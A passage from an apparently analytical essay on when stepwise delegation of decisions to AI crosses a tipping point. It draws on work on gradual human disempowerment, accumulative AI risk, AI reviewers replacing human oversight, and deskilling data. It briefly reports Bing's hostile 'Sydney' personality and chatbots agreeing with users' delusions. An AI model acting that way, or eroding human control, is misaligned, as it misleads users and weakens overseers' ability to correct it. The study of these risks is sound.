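which is slightly more than the gain. A favourable estimate of the next step's risk is therefore only as good as the official's confidence in the reasoning behind it.

If each of the 1,000 transfers carried the official's estimated 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 1 percent, but the managers put it at 20 percent. If the official is right about parking appeals, either the managers are too pessimistic or other transfers are much more dangerous.

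### Steps that remove a buffer

Some of those more dangerous transfers may weaken the buffers. Suppose the agency has handed over 600 kinds of decision, each with the three independent buffers described above, and the next proposal is to let an AI system do the reviewing. Like the others, this transfer would save 10 units. But if the new reviewer caught none of the serious faults that people used to catch, the chance of catastrophe from each of the 600 existing systems would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The combined chance would rise from about 0.6 percent to about 5.8 percent. This increase amounts to an expected harm of roughly 5,200 units, over 500 times the gain.

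If an AI reviewer caught half of those faults, the expected harm would be lower but still over 2,000 units. With these numbers, an AI reviewer would be worth using only if it were almost as good as the people it replaced. A reviewer better than those people would lower the risk. Anthropic reported such a reduction when an automated check replaced users' approvals in Claude Code.

If the new reviewer caught nothing, each later transfer would carry a risk of 1 in 10,000, equal to the break-even figure, even though the decisions themselves had not changed. An official who relied on an estimate made before the change in reviewing would understate the risk tenfold.

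Buffers can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. A clerk who no longer handles parking appeals may stay on the staff list for years while losing the skill to decide one. A recovery procedure that worked in a test may fail after the supplier changes its software. In such cases no single transfer appears to have removed the buffer, and the official who proposes the next transfer will find the staff and the written procedure still in place. To estimate the risk properly, the official would have to ask whether the buffers would work today and how much the transfer would weaken them.

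The order of transfers also matters. An agency could hand over routine decisions first, while people kept reviewing them, and hand over the review last or never. If it made 999 transfers that each saved 10 units and kept human review, it would still save 9,990 of the 10,000 units it hoped to gain.

### If a rival would take the step anyway

The calculations so far assume that if the agency refrains from a step, the step does not happen. But if a firm has competitors, its refusal may only change who takes the step, as with George, the chemist in Venkatesh's example.

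This excuse applies to shared losses, such as the loss of human influence over a whole economy, but not to losses that fall only on the organization that delegates. Suppose a bank is considering letting AI decide its loan applications, and the danger is that the bank will no longer be able to run its own loan department. A rival's decisions cannot cause that loss, so the bank avoids the danger by refraining.

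Replacement also requires that the rival act *because* the bank refrained. If the rival will automate its own lending whatever the bank does, the bank's step adds to the total. So "They will do it anyway" is often a weaker excuse than it sounds. Replacement needs something limited that passes from one party to another, such as George's job. Venkatesh gives the example of emissions trading, in which a firm that needs fewer permits leaves them for others to buy. For the bank, the limited thing might be its customers. If they leave for a cheaper automated lender, an AI system will decide the same applications.

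Suppose the bank's step has an expected harm *H* to society, and *r* is the chance that an equivalent step replaces it if the bank refrains. Refraining then prevents an expected harm of

(1 − *r*) × *H*.

With full replacement, *r* is 1 and refraining prevents nothing. *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (Pinkert 2015) gives a realistic example. A rich warlord buys as many weapons as he has child soldiers to carry them, even if the price rises a little. An arms dealer who refuses to sell to him knows that another dealer will supply the same number.

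Partial replacement is probably more common. Venkatesh expects that someone who cuts their emissions by a tonne reduces the total by less than a tonne, because other people use some of what was saved. The estimate for chickens shows the same effect. Extra purchases raise the price, so other people buy fewer, which is one reason a million purchases do not lead to a million more birds. If the bank's step has an expected harm of 20 units and a gain of 10, refraining is still better if *r* is below one half. If *r* is 60 percent, refraining would prevent only 8 units of harm and give up a gain of 10.

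George's rival might also pursue more dangerous research than George would, as Venkatesh notes. Similarly, if a careless lender's version of the step had an expected harm of 40 units, a 50% chance of being replaced by that lender would cancel the whole benefit of refraining. But a slow replacement would leave some benefit. If the rival needed two years to take over the bank's customers, people would keep making those decisions for two more years.

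Restraint can also lead others to hold back. In another of Pinkert's examples, Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river. Each employs 100 people, and a fishing community of 100 lives downstream. The waste from either factory is enough to kill all the fish. A factory that produces cleanly while the other pollutes will go out of business. The number of people who keep their livelihoods depends on both owners:

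| | Ben pollutes | Ben produces cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pollutes | 200 | 100 |
| Ann produces cleanly | 100 | 300 |

If Ben will pollute whatever Ann does, she makes matters worse by producing cleanly. But if Ben would follow her example, producing cleanly raises the number from 200 to 300. Pinkert argues that when both owners pollute and neither would have followed the other, each acts rightly given what the other will do. He faults their unwillingness to cooperate, and proposes that people should also be *disposed* to do their part if others do theirs.

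The bank therefore has to consider how its rivals would respond to its restraint, as well as what they are doing now. A rival might be automating only because it expects the bank to do so. If there is a 25 percent chance that the bank's restraint would lead a rival to drop a similar plan, and no chance of replacement, refraining prevents an expected 20 + (0.25 × 20) = 25 units of harm. A public commitment, an industry agreement or a new rule could raise that chance, but rivals cannot respond to the bank's restraint if they don't know about it.

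Chappell applies a similar test to buffers in *When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020). The test compares *B*, the number of people who would have to change their behaviour to get past the buffers and reach the next threshold, with *C*, the number who would change it if morality required them to. If *B* is larger than *C*, these people cannot achieve anything even together, so a theory that excuses each of them does not make them do worse as a group. If *C* is at least as large as *B*, Chappell argues, none of them has special reason to be confident that the buffers will hold. Suppose that a country will keep a workforce able to assess loans as long as 20 of its 100 banks employ people to do it. If only 5 banks are willing, their restraint is futile. If between 15 and 30 are willing and nobody knows how many, each may well be needed. But if everybody knew that exactly 30 would hold out,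 no single bank's restraint would make a difference, so the test depends on uncertainty about the number as well as on its size.

### Contributing to a loss that would have happened anyway

An outcome is *overdetermined* when more than enough causes are present to bring it about. The agency's loss of control is overdetermined if 640 transfers are enough to cause it and the agency makes all 1,000. Some philosophers argue that an act can contribute to a harm even if the harm would have occurred without it.

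In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) imagines 10,000 strangers who each throw a rock at a man called Chen. All the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have killed him. Each thrower can truthfully say that Chen would have died anyway. Yet it is hard to accept that none of them helped cause his death, since the rocks killed him.

To explain this, Katz uses a test from legal theory. An act counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Suppose a motion needs three votes and gets four, from A, B, C and D. The votes of A, B and C are enough to pass it, but those of B and C alone are not. A's vote is therefore one of the causes, although the motion would have passed without it. By the same test, the transfer of parking appeals helped cause the agency's loss of control, because it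 belongs to many sets of exactly 640 transfers that would have been enough. Katz claims only that the test fits people's judgments about such cases, not that it is the correct theory of causation.

Katz also admits that one contribution among so many may be very small, and that this leaves open how strong a reason anyone has to avoid making it. An example of Nefsky's, which Nye and colleagues discuss, suggests that the reason can be close to nothing. Three people meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for 4 dollars each and gives no change. One has a 5-dollar bill, another has a 10-dollar bill and the third has only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars. Adding the quarter would bring the total to 15.25 dollars, which still buys only three, so the third person seems to have little reason to put it in.

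This wider notion of a cause doesn't help the triggering argument, which multiplies a loss by the chance that a step makes the difference. If the official knows that the agency will end up hundreds of transfers past its threshold, that chance is zero, however many sets the transfer belongs to. Otherwise, the transfer may still make the difference, and the ordinary calculation of expected harm already includes that possibility.

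People can also cause overdetermination. Budolfson observes that factory farmers could protect their customers from blame by deliberately raising so many surplus animals that no purchase had any effect, even though this would increase the animals' suffering. Managers would protect their officials in the same way if they approved far more transfers than it takes to lose control. Each official could then say that one transfer made no difference, but the managers could not say this of their decision to approve all 1,000, because the agency would have kept control if they had stopped at 600.

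## What is known about tipping points in delegation to AI

In the example, stopping at 600 transfers saves the agency only because the threshold is set at 640, and real managers have no such number to go by. Researchers have described how a society could lose control of its institutions by delegating too much, and studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how people hand work to AI and what happens to their skills. None of this research locates a threshold, but it gives some idea of whether the harm might arrive all at once, in stages, or a little with every step.

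### A cliff, a staircase or a slope

Suppose the managers' fear is justified, and the full handover will cause the agency a loss of 100,000 units. If the harm is a *cliff*, one transfer causes the whole loss and the others cause none. If it is a *staircase*, the loss comes in stages, so the agency might become unable to run its housing office at one point and its tax office at another. If it is a *slope*, every transfer causes a small part of the loss.

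The table gives the staircase ten equal stairs and assumes that the cliff or the stairs could be anywhere among the 1,000 transfers.

| Shape | Chance that a given transfer adds to the loss | Amount it adds | Loss after 500 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | Either 0 or 100,000, with equal chances |
| Staircase | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | About 50,000 |
| Slope | Certain | 100 | 50,000 |

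In every row, a transfer adds an expected 100 units, or 20 at the managers' estimate of the risk, so the shape makes no difference to the calculation before the first transfer, but it does later. After 500 transfers on a slope, an agency with good records can see what it has lost and can save the other half by stopping. On a staircase, losing the first office warns the agency about the other nine. On a cliff, the agency gets no warning, and it gains nothing by stopping once it has gone over.

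Recovering from a tipping point can also take more than undoing the step that triggered it. If the last housing clerks left after the 300th transfer, cancelling that transfer would not bring them back. The agency would have to recruit and train new clerks, and the longer it waited, the fewer people would be left to teach them.

### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to run. People influence them deliberately, by voting or boycotting companies, and also without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence is probably more important, but hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI would weaken this influence by doing work that people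 do now.

In the economy, the decline could be gradual. Pay for labour has made up around 60 percent of US output for over a century, and people spend their wages on what they want, which gives firms a reason to produce it. If AI systems did more of the work, that share could fall a percentage point at a time. But the paper also includes a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers who judged delegation by their pay would therefore think at first that it was going well.

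Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment looks gradual and pleasant. Absolute disempowerment would have a tipping point for each household, when its income no longer covered food and rent. Households would reach that point at different times, so a whole country would decline roughly in steps.

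Delegation gets harder to reverse in the economy because people stop learning skills that they expect AI to make worthless. A profession of 1,000 people might lose 40 to retirement every year and replace them with 40 trainees. If students stop enrolling, only 600 members remain after ten years, even though employers have dismissed no one and delegated no tasks. Taking on 40 trainees a year again would barely rebuild the profession, because most of them would replace retirees. Skills can therefore be lost before tasks are delegated, and counting delegated tasks would not reveal that loss.

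Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas used to need people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create and pass on content could keep such an ideology going. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and did little harm. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

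Most of the cultural change from delegation to AI would be gradual, but network effects could speed it up sharply. Each person who relies on AI for news, entertainment and company makes it a little harder for others to stay out, until opting out becomes impractical. Going back would be difficult because culture shapes what people want, and those who grew up with the new arrangements might see nothing to reverse.

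The best candidate for a tipping point is the automation of a state's security forces. Even a dictatorship needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or let a government fall. Automating part of these forces would only weaken this check, but the check would be gone once the government could put down a revolt without anyone who might refuse. People who wanted to reverse the automation would then have lost their last means of forcing the government to do so, and reversal would depend on its consent.

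Taxes and laws would probably change more gradually. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits with *rentier states*, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. The share of government revenue from AI could rise slightly each year. Laws drafted by AI could also become steadily more complex, until citizens needed AI to understand the rules they wanted to repeal.

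These changes may reinforce one another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would protect people's spending power, but they would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. The paper calls this "shifting the burden".

A small calculation shows how such feedback can turn a slope into a cliff. Measure human influence on some scale, and suppose that each point lost in one round causes a further loss of *r* points in the next. An initial loss of one point then grows to

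1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.5, the total loss is 2 points. If *r* is 0.9, it is 10 points. If *r* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the decline continues until no influence is left. A society could therefore see modest losses for years while *r* rose slowly, and then lose nearly everything after one more change no larger than the others. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate anything like *r*. They list the "key thresholds or tipping points" among the open research questions. They also list metrics that might help, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

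### A long weakening before a sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster, with an *accumulative* hypothesis. On this hypothesis, gradual decline and sudden collapse are parts of the same process. Many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

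Her illustration is set in 2040, when fake content has made public debate nearly impossible and cheap connected devices have given criminals a way into homes and power stations. Automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

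An example with invented numbers shows what this pattern implies for a single delegation step. Suppose a society's resilience is the largest shock it can absorb, and that shocks exceed 90 points one year in 100, 80 points one year in 50, and 70 points one year in 25. A society with a resilience of 90 then has a 1 percent chance of collapse each year. If delegation lowers its resilience to 80, the chance rises to 2 percent, and at 70 it is 4 percent. The second loss of ten points adds twice as much risk as the first because shocks between 70 and 80 points are more common than shocks between 80 and 90. Later steps would therefore be more dangerous than earlier ones even if each lowered resilience by the same amount.

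Suppose a shock of 75 points arrives, and the society collapses because its resilience has fallen below 75. The triggering step is the transfer that took resilience below that level, which may have happened years earlier without any visible effect. Nobody could have identified that transfer at the time, even with a perfect measure of resilience, because which transfer mattered depended on the size of a future shock.

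Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's societies are far more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that damage can spread around the world, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

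The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find, as financial regulators do. Her proposal is sensible, but in making it she concedes that the measurements do not yet exist. She leaves the value of critical thresholds outside her paper's scope and describes early warning signals as an open question. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classes gradual loss of control as non-linear and as the work of many agents, so watching one company or one system would not be enough.

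### Whether people would notice and change course

Societies usually respond when a technology takes away people's work. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for modelling only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they leave out the strikes, protests, laws and political movements that would counteract it, and so treat people as onlookers.

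Jedlička's historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects resistance to grow because AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The United States, the European Union and China have different institutions and are adopting AI at different speeds, so their paths may diverge.

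If he is right, resistance could remove a tipping point altogether. Suppose each point of lost influence would cause a further loss of 1.2 points, enough for a runaway decline, but public resistance wins back 0.4 of a point for each point lost. The net feedback is then 0.8, and an initial loss of one point grows to a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points, which is serious but limited.

The criticism somewhat overstates what the two accounts leave out. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes local recoveries, and she asks at what point corrective feedback stops being strong enough. Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether states, markets and culture could keep one another in check. They answer that companies replacing workers with AI would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that a government with automated security forces could stop protests early. A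 country that restrained AI might also fall behind economically, so that the most powerful economies would be those where people had the least control.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on timing. Resistance works while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. People would have to organise before that changed, but in the wage model of Kulveit and colleagues, pay rises in the early years, which gives people little reason to revolt. The historical examples are also only partly encouraging. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. He also describes how societies get locked into early choices, as Britain did when an 1846 law set its railway gauge, and he warns that escaping past technological traps does not guarantee escaping this one.

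People can also notice a danger without stopping. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its own research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The company continued to delegate research to AI despite his warning.

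Public resistance may also have tipping points. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the moment when people's expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. One more transfer of control to AI could therefore trigger a backlash that protects human control. In principle, an official who counts the chance that a transfer crosses a dangerous threshold should subtract the chance that it provokes such a backlash, but nobody has estimated either one.

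### How much work people hand over whole

How much of a task people hand over to AI, rather than share with it, depends partly on the product. In its June report on how people use its AI model Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared ordinary conversations with sessions in Claude Code. A classifier sorted the outputs into types, such as blog posts or spreadsheets, and rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 output types, by an average of 0.37 points. About two thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of task.

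The contrast is clearest for blog posts, which typically took 13 rounds of exchange between the user and Claude in conversation but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Part of the gap might come from the more capable models that Claude Code users tend to choose, but among sessions using the same model, Sonnet, Claude still had 0.26 points more autonomy in Claude Code. People can apparently move from sharing a task to handing it over by switching programs, without deciding to give up any control.

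But use has not moved steadily toward delegation. Anthropic (2026) found that collaborative use was slightly higher during a week in February than in November 2025, both in its chat service and among businesses that connect to Claude directly. Users may be collaborating on more of the work they do in chat while using other products for the tasks they want to hand over.

People also seem to stay involved in higher-paid work. In conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn as in the lowest-paid third, but users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic reads this as a sign that AI is adding to people's work rather than replacing it.

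These figures describe how people divided a task, which is at most half of what a threshold depends on. It also depends on whether people can take the task back. A writer who sends one prompt may still be able to write the post alone, and can refuse to publish the AI's version. Another may have lost the habit of writing and publish whatever the AI produces. Their sessions look the same in the data. The report also doesn't give the overall share of work that people hand over entirely, and even an exact share, such as 30 percent, wouldn't show how much of that work they could take back.

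### Research tasks at OpenAI

For one kind of work, there are figures on what AI can finish alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents, which are programs like Claude Code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results as percentages of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

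| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| Four to eight hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

The rate doubled for the shorter tasks in seven months and nearly tripled for the longer ones. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, and that OpenAI says people are still central to developing AI.

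Steady progress on single tasks can produce a much more abrupt change in whole projects. If a project has ten tasks that must all succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently, agents with a 46 percent success rate per task would finish about 1 project in 2,400 without help. At 79 percent they would finish about 9 percent of projects, at 95 percent about 60 percent, and at 99 percent about 90 percent. The need for people would fall only slightly over most of that range, then quickly near the end. Real projects allow second attempts, so the drop would come at a lower success rate per task.

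Figures like OpenAI's could thus help show when an organisation is about to stop needing people for a kind of work. In October 2026 OpenAI had not reached that point, since people still had to step in on more than half of even the shorter tasks. But a company can lose the ability to take work back well before its agents can do everything. If its researchers had stopped practising the tasks that agents handle well, such as monitoring training runs, the loss would not show in the agents' high success rate. To find the point at which it could no longer take work back, OpenAI would have to measure how well its researchers worked without agents, and whether that was changing.

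### What happens to judgment and skill

People's judgment can weaken within a single session, as it did among Anthropic's testers, who stopped fewer dangerous commands as the requests went on, though a tester might recover by the next morning. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes more serious harm, including documented cases in which intensive use of a chatbot accompanied delusions, sometimes because the system agreed with whatever the user believed. These cases show that AI can damage judgment, but not how often it does or how much use is too much.

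In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic began in April 2026, some 68 percent felt that they learned more with AI, and 57 percent felt that it had made their skills more valuable. Anthropic linked about 9,700 responses to samples of each person's sessions. People who handed over whole tasks reported learning at the same rate as everyone else. The sample leaned heavily towards programmers and managers, excluded infrequent users, and relied on self-assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that people's skills can erode even while they feel they are learning more, so the survey does not rule out a decline.

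*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested skill more directly, by examining how well doctors who regularly used AI performed colonoscopies without it. The AI helps them spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers used past records from four centres in Poland to compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Every participating doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

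Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. That is 60 fewer patients per 1,000 with a detected adenoma, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16 to 105. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. It was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers.

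The study cannot prove that AI caused the decline, because it did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived. Busier doctors might miss more growths whether or not they have AI. A stronger study would compare doctors who use AI with similar doctors who have the same workload but don't use it.

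Even if AI did cause the whole decline, two averages cannot show whether it was gradual or sudden. Every doctor might have become slightly worse with each assisted examination, which would be a slope. Or most might have kept their skill while a few lost much of it after some number of examinations, which would look more like a set of cliffs. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test the same doctors repeatedly as they used AI more. They could then take the AI away for several months and test the doctors again to see whether the skill returned. The answer would matter to anyone planning to take decisions back from AI, because a health service could recover much more easily from a loss that a month of practice repairs than from one that requires training new doctors.

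## The risk of the next step after many have passed without disaster

An agency might hand over 900 of its 1,000 kinds of decision and apparently still control all of them. One official might take this record as evidence that the next transfer is very likely to be safe too. A colleague might reply that if the agency has a breaking point, it must be getting close. Either could be right, depending on how the danger works.

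The dispute is about the *hazard*, the chance that the next step crosses the threshold given that no earlier step has. It equals the chance, as judged at the start, that this particular step will be the one that crosses, divided by the chance of getting that far without crossing. For example, a newborn has little chance of dying at age 95, but someone who has reached 95 has a substantial chance of dying within the year.

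### The agency after 900 safe transfers

Suppose the managers are certain that a threshold lies at one of the 1,000 transfers and think each is equally likely. The hazard of the first transfer is then 1 in 1,000. If 900 transfers pass safely, the threshold must be among the last 100, so the hazard of the 901st is 1 in 100, ten times that of the first.

The managers in the running example put the chance of a threshold at only 20 percent, so their first transfer had a hazard of 0.20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002. At the start, they had an 82 percent chance of making 900 safe transfers: 80 percent because there may be no threshold, and 2 percent because it may lie among the last 100. The hazard of the next transfer is therefore

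0.0002 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.00024.

The risk of the next transfer is only slightly higher than before, and even at the 1,000th transfer it would be no more than 0.00025. The chance that a threshold still lies ahead has fallen from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent. The official can reasonably feel safer about the rest of the handover while the colleague feels more nervous about the next transfer.

The same thing happens when people look for something they have lost. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe someone looking for a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen to 33 percent, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10 percent to 33. If *L* is the initial chance that the object is in one of *n* equally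 likely places, the chance of finding it in the next place after *k* failures is

*L*/(*n* − *kL*).

With *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 900, this gives the agency's 0.01 when *L* is 1 and its 0.00024 when *L* is 0.2.

A rising hazard does not make it better to go early. Falk and colleagues take an example from a Graham Greene novel, in which six guests each pull a cracker, one of which may contain a bomb. One guest pushes to the front because she thinks the odds will never be as good again. But if there is an even chance of a bomb, then before anyone starts, every guest has the same 1 in 12 chance of setting it off, whatever their place in the queue. The last guest would face a 1 in 7 chance, but only if the other five had survived. Moving parking appeals from 901st place to first would likewise make no difference to the risk of the full handover.

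The record has the opposite effect if each transfer carries its own separate risk, such as a hidden fault that could lock the staff out. Suppose the managers do not know how large this risk is but believe that it is the same for every transfer. The 900 safe transfers are then a sample from which they can learn. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about such a chance with a *beta distribution*. A Beta(1, 4999) distribution works as if the managers had already seen 5,000 transfers, one of which ended in disaster, so they begin with an estimate of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. After 900 safe transfers the estimate is

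1 ÷ (5,000 + 900) ≈ 0.00017.

The risk from the next transfer has fallen, but slowly. The agency would need 5,000 safe transfers for the risk to reach the break-even chance of 1 in 10,000, and it has only 1,000 to make.

All of these figures assume that the managers would notice a disaster at once. Suppose instead that the chance of a threshold is still 20 percent but crossing it has no visible effect for years. The agency would then have the same clean record whether or not it had crossed, so the managers would learn nothing from it. The chance that the next transfer is the triggering step is still 0.0002, and there is also a 0.20 × 0.90 = 18 percent chance that the agency has already crossed the threshold.

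| What the managers believe | Chance that the first transfer triggers the loss | Chance that the 901st does | Expected harm of the 901st |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold certainly exists | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1,000 units |
| There is a 20 percent chance of a threshold | 0.0002 | 0.00024 | 24 units |
| Every transfer has the same unknown risk | 0.0002 | 0.00017 | 17 units |
| There is a 20 percent chance of a threshold, and crossing gives no early sign | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 20 units |

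The last column assumes that the agency would otherwise stop at 900. Each transfer gains 10 units, so the agency should stop under all four beliefs.

The record of 900 safe transfers gives little help in choosing between the beliefs. It counts heavily against the belief that a threshold certainly exists and that crossing it would be obvious, because the agency would then have had only a 10 percent chance of getting this far. But the chance would have been 82 percent with a possible threshold and about 85 percent with the same unknown risk at every transfer, and those figures are too close to favor either belief. With a silent threshold, a clean record was certain. The managers would therefore have to look at what the transfers do. If each one uses up part of a shared reserve of trained staff, the danger grows as the reserve shrinks. If the systems can fail only one at a time and for unrelated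 reasons, past transfers are a fair guide to the next.

### Learning about a tipping point by approaching it

Climate economists have studied the same problem for global warming. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, modelled a policymaker who does not know at what temperature the climate would change abruptly and irreversibly, and who learns about it by watching how the climate responds. Li and colleagues, in *The Economics of Tipping Points*, explain the learning rule. The policymaker considers every temperature between today's and some upper limit equally likely to be the threshold. If the world warms without an abrupt change, the policymaker concludes that the temperatures reached so far are safe and that the threshold lies in what remains. The hazard of the next period is then

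planned warming ÷ distance left to the upper limit.

Half a degree of warming carries a 12.5 percent risk when the upper limit is 4 degrees away, and a 50 percent risk when it is 1 degree away. The agency's hazard rose in this way when its managers were certain that a threshold existed. Lemoine and Traeger found that the possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax by a growing amount over time and lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

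Gerlagh and Liski reached a different result by allowing for the possibility that there is no danger. In their model, which Li and colleagues also describe, the yearly hazard is either zero or some fixed positive number, and each year without disaster makes a hazard of zero more likely. The best carbon tax then grows more slowly than the economy, whereas under Lemoine and Traeger's rule it grows faster.

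The agency could reason in the same way. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that every transfer carries a 1 in 1,000 risk, and an 80 percent chance that none carries any. The first transfer again has a hazard of 0.0002. After 900 safe transfers, the chance that transfers are risky has fallen to about 9 percent, and the hazard to about 0.00009. The next transfer has an expected harm of roughly 9 units and a gain of 10, so an official who should have opposed the first transfer could now support the 901st. This conclusion depends as much on the managers' initial assumptions as on the 900 safe transfers.

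If crossing the threshold would be obvious at once, every level already reached is safe to keep. Li and colleagues report that the best policy is then often to stay put, because going further risks the catastrophe and going back gives up benefits without making anyone safer. If the managers think there was a 20 percent chance of a visible threshold, stopping at 900 decisions avoids about 2,440 units of expected harm and gives up 1,000 units of gain. Taking back those 900 decisions would give up another 9,000 units without reducing the risk.

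This advice changes if the threshold can move. The same review describes systems in which a level that was safe for years becomes unsafe when outside conditions get worse. An agency that copes with 900 transfers in an ordinary year might not cope in the year its main software supplier goes bankrupt. Staying at 900 would then carry a risk every year, and taking some decisions back could lower that risk.

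These ways of updating also apply to delegation, but progress toward a threshold is harder to measure. Climate models can measure it in degrees. A count of transfers is much cruder, since handing over child protection cases might bring an agency closer to losing control than handing over parking appeals and building permits together.

### When the harm takes years to appear

Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare a delayed catastrophe to skating on ice that thins as the skater moves away from shore. The first crack triggers the catastrophe, but the ice may hold for a while before it breaks, and in their model the skater does not notice the crack. They call the chance that a catastrophe is already on its way the *legacy of the past*. Their introductory example is the Greenland ice sheet, which melts so slowly that nobody knows whether the world passed the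 critical temperature in the 1970s or has yet to reach it.

Much of the harm that people fear from delegation, such as the loss of skills, would also be slow, and an agency might not discover it until a system failed. Until then, the agency's record would look the same whether or not it could still recover. The silent threshold, with its 18 percent chance that the damage is already done, therefore models lost skills better than the cases in which the agency would notice at once.

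Most slow harms eventually become visible, so the managers can learn something from a long enough quiet period. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, point out that the same total number of transfers can therefore justify different beliefs, depending on when the transfers were made. Suppose that once an agency has crossed its threshold, there is a 20 percent chance each year that the damage becomes visible. One agency made all 900 transfers ten years ago, and another made them last year. Neither has seen any damage. The chance that the agency has already crossed its threshold is about 2 percent for the first and 15 percent for the second. A government that moves half its operations to AI in two years, as the United Arab Emirates plans to, could learn little about slow harms from two quiet years.

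A recovery exercise, in which the agency tries to run its services without AI, can partly replace waiting. If the exercise would expose a crossed threshold nine times out of ten, passing it lowers the chance that the threshold has been crossed from 18 percent to about 2 percent. But the exercise has to resemble a real recovery. Asking three experienced clerks to process last year's parking appeals would not show whether the agency could staff 900 kinds of work again.

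When stopping further transfers isn't enough to prevent the damage, the agency can sometimes still prevent it by taking back earlier ones in time. Li and colleagues describe a model by Crépin and Nævdal in which pressure on a system builds up as stress, and the system breaks when the stress gets too high. Suppose an agency makes 900 transfers at once, its stress starts at zero and closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 900 each year, and it breaks at 700. The stress is 664 after six years and 711 after seven, so the agency breaks in the seventh year although it has made no more transfers. If it took back 250 decisions at the end of the sixth year, the stress would fall towards 650 and the agency would survive.

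### Whether to go on, stop or turn back

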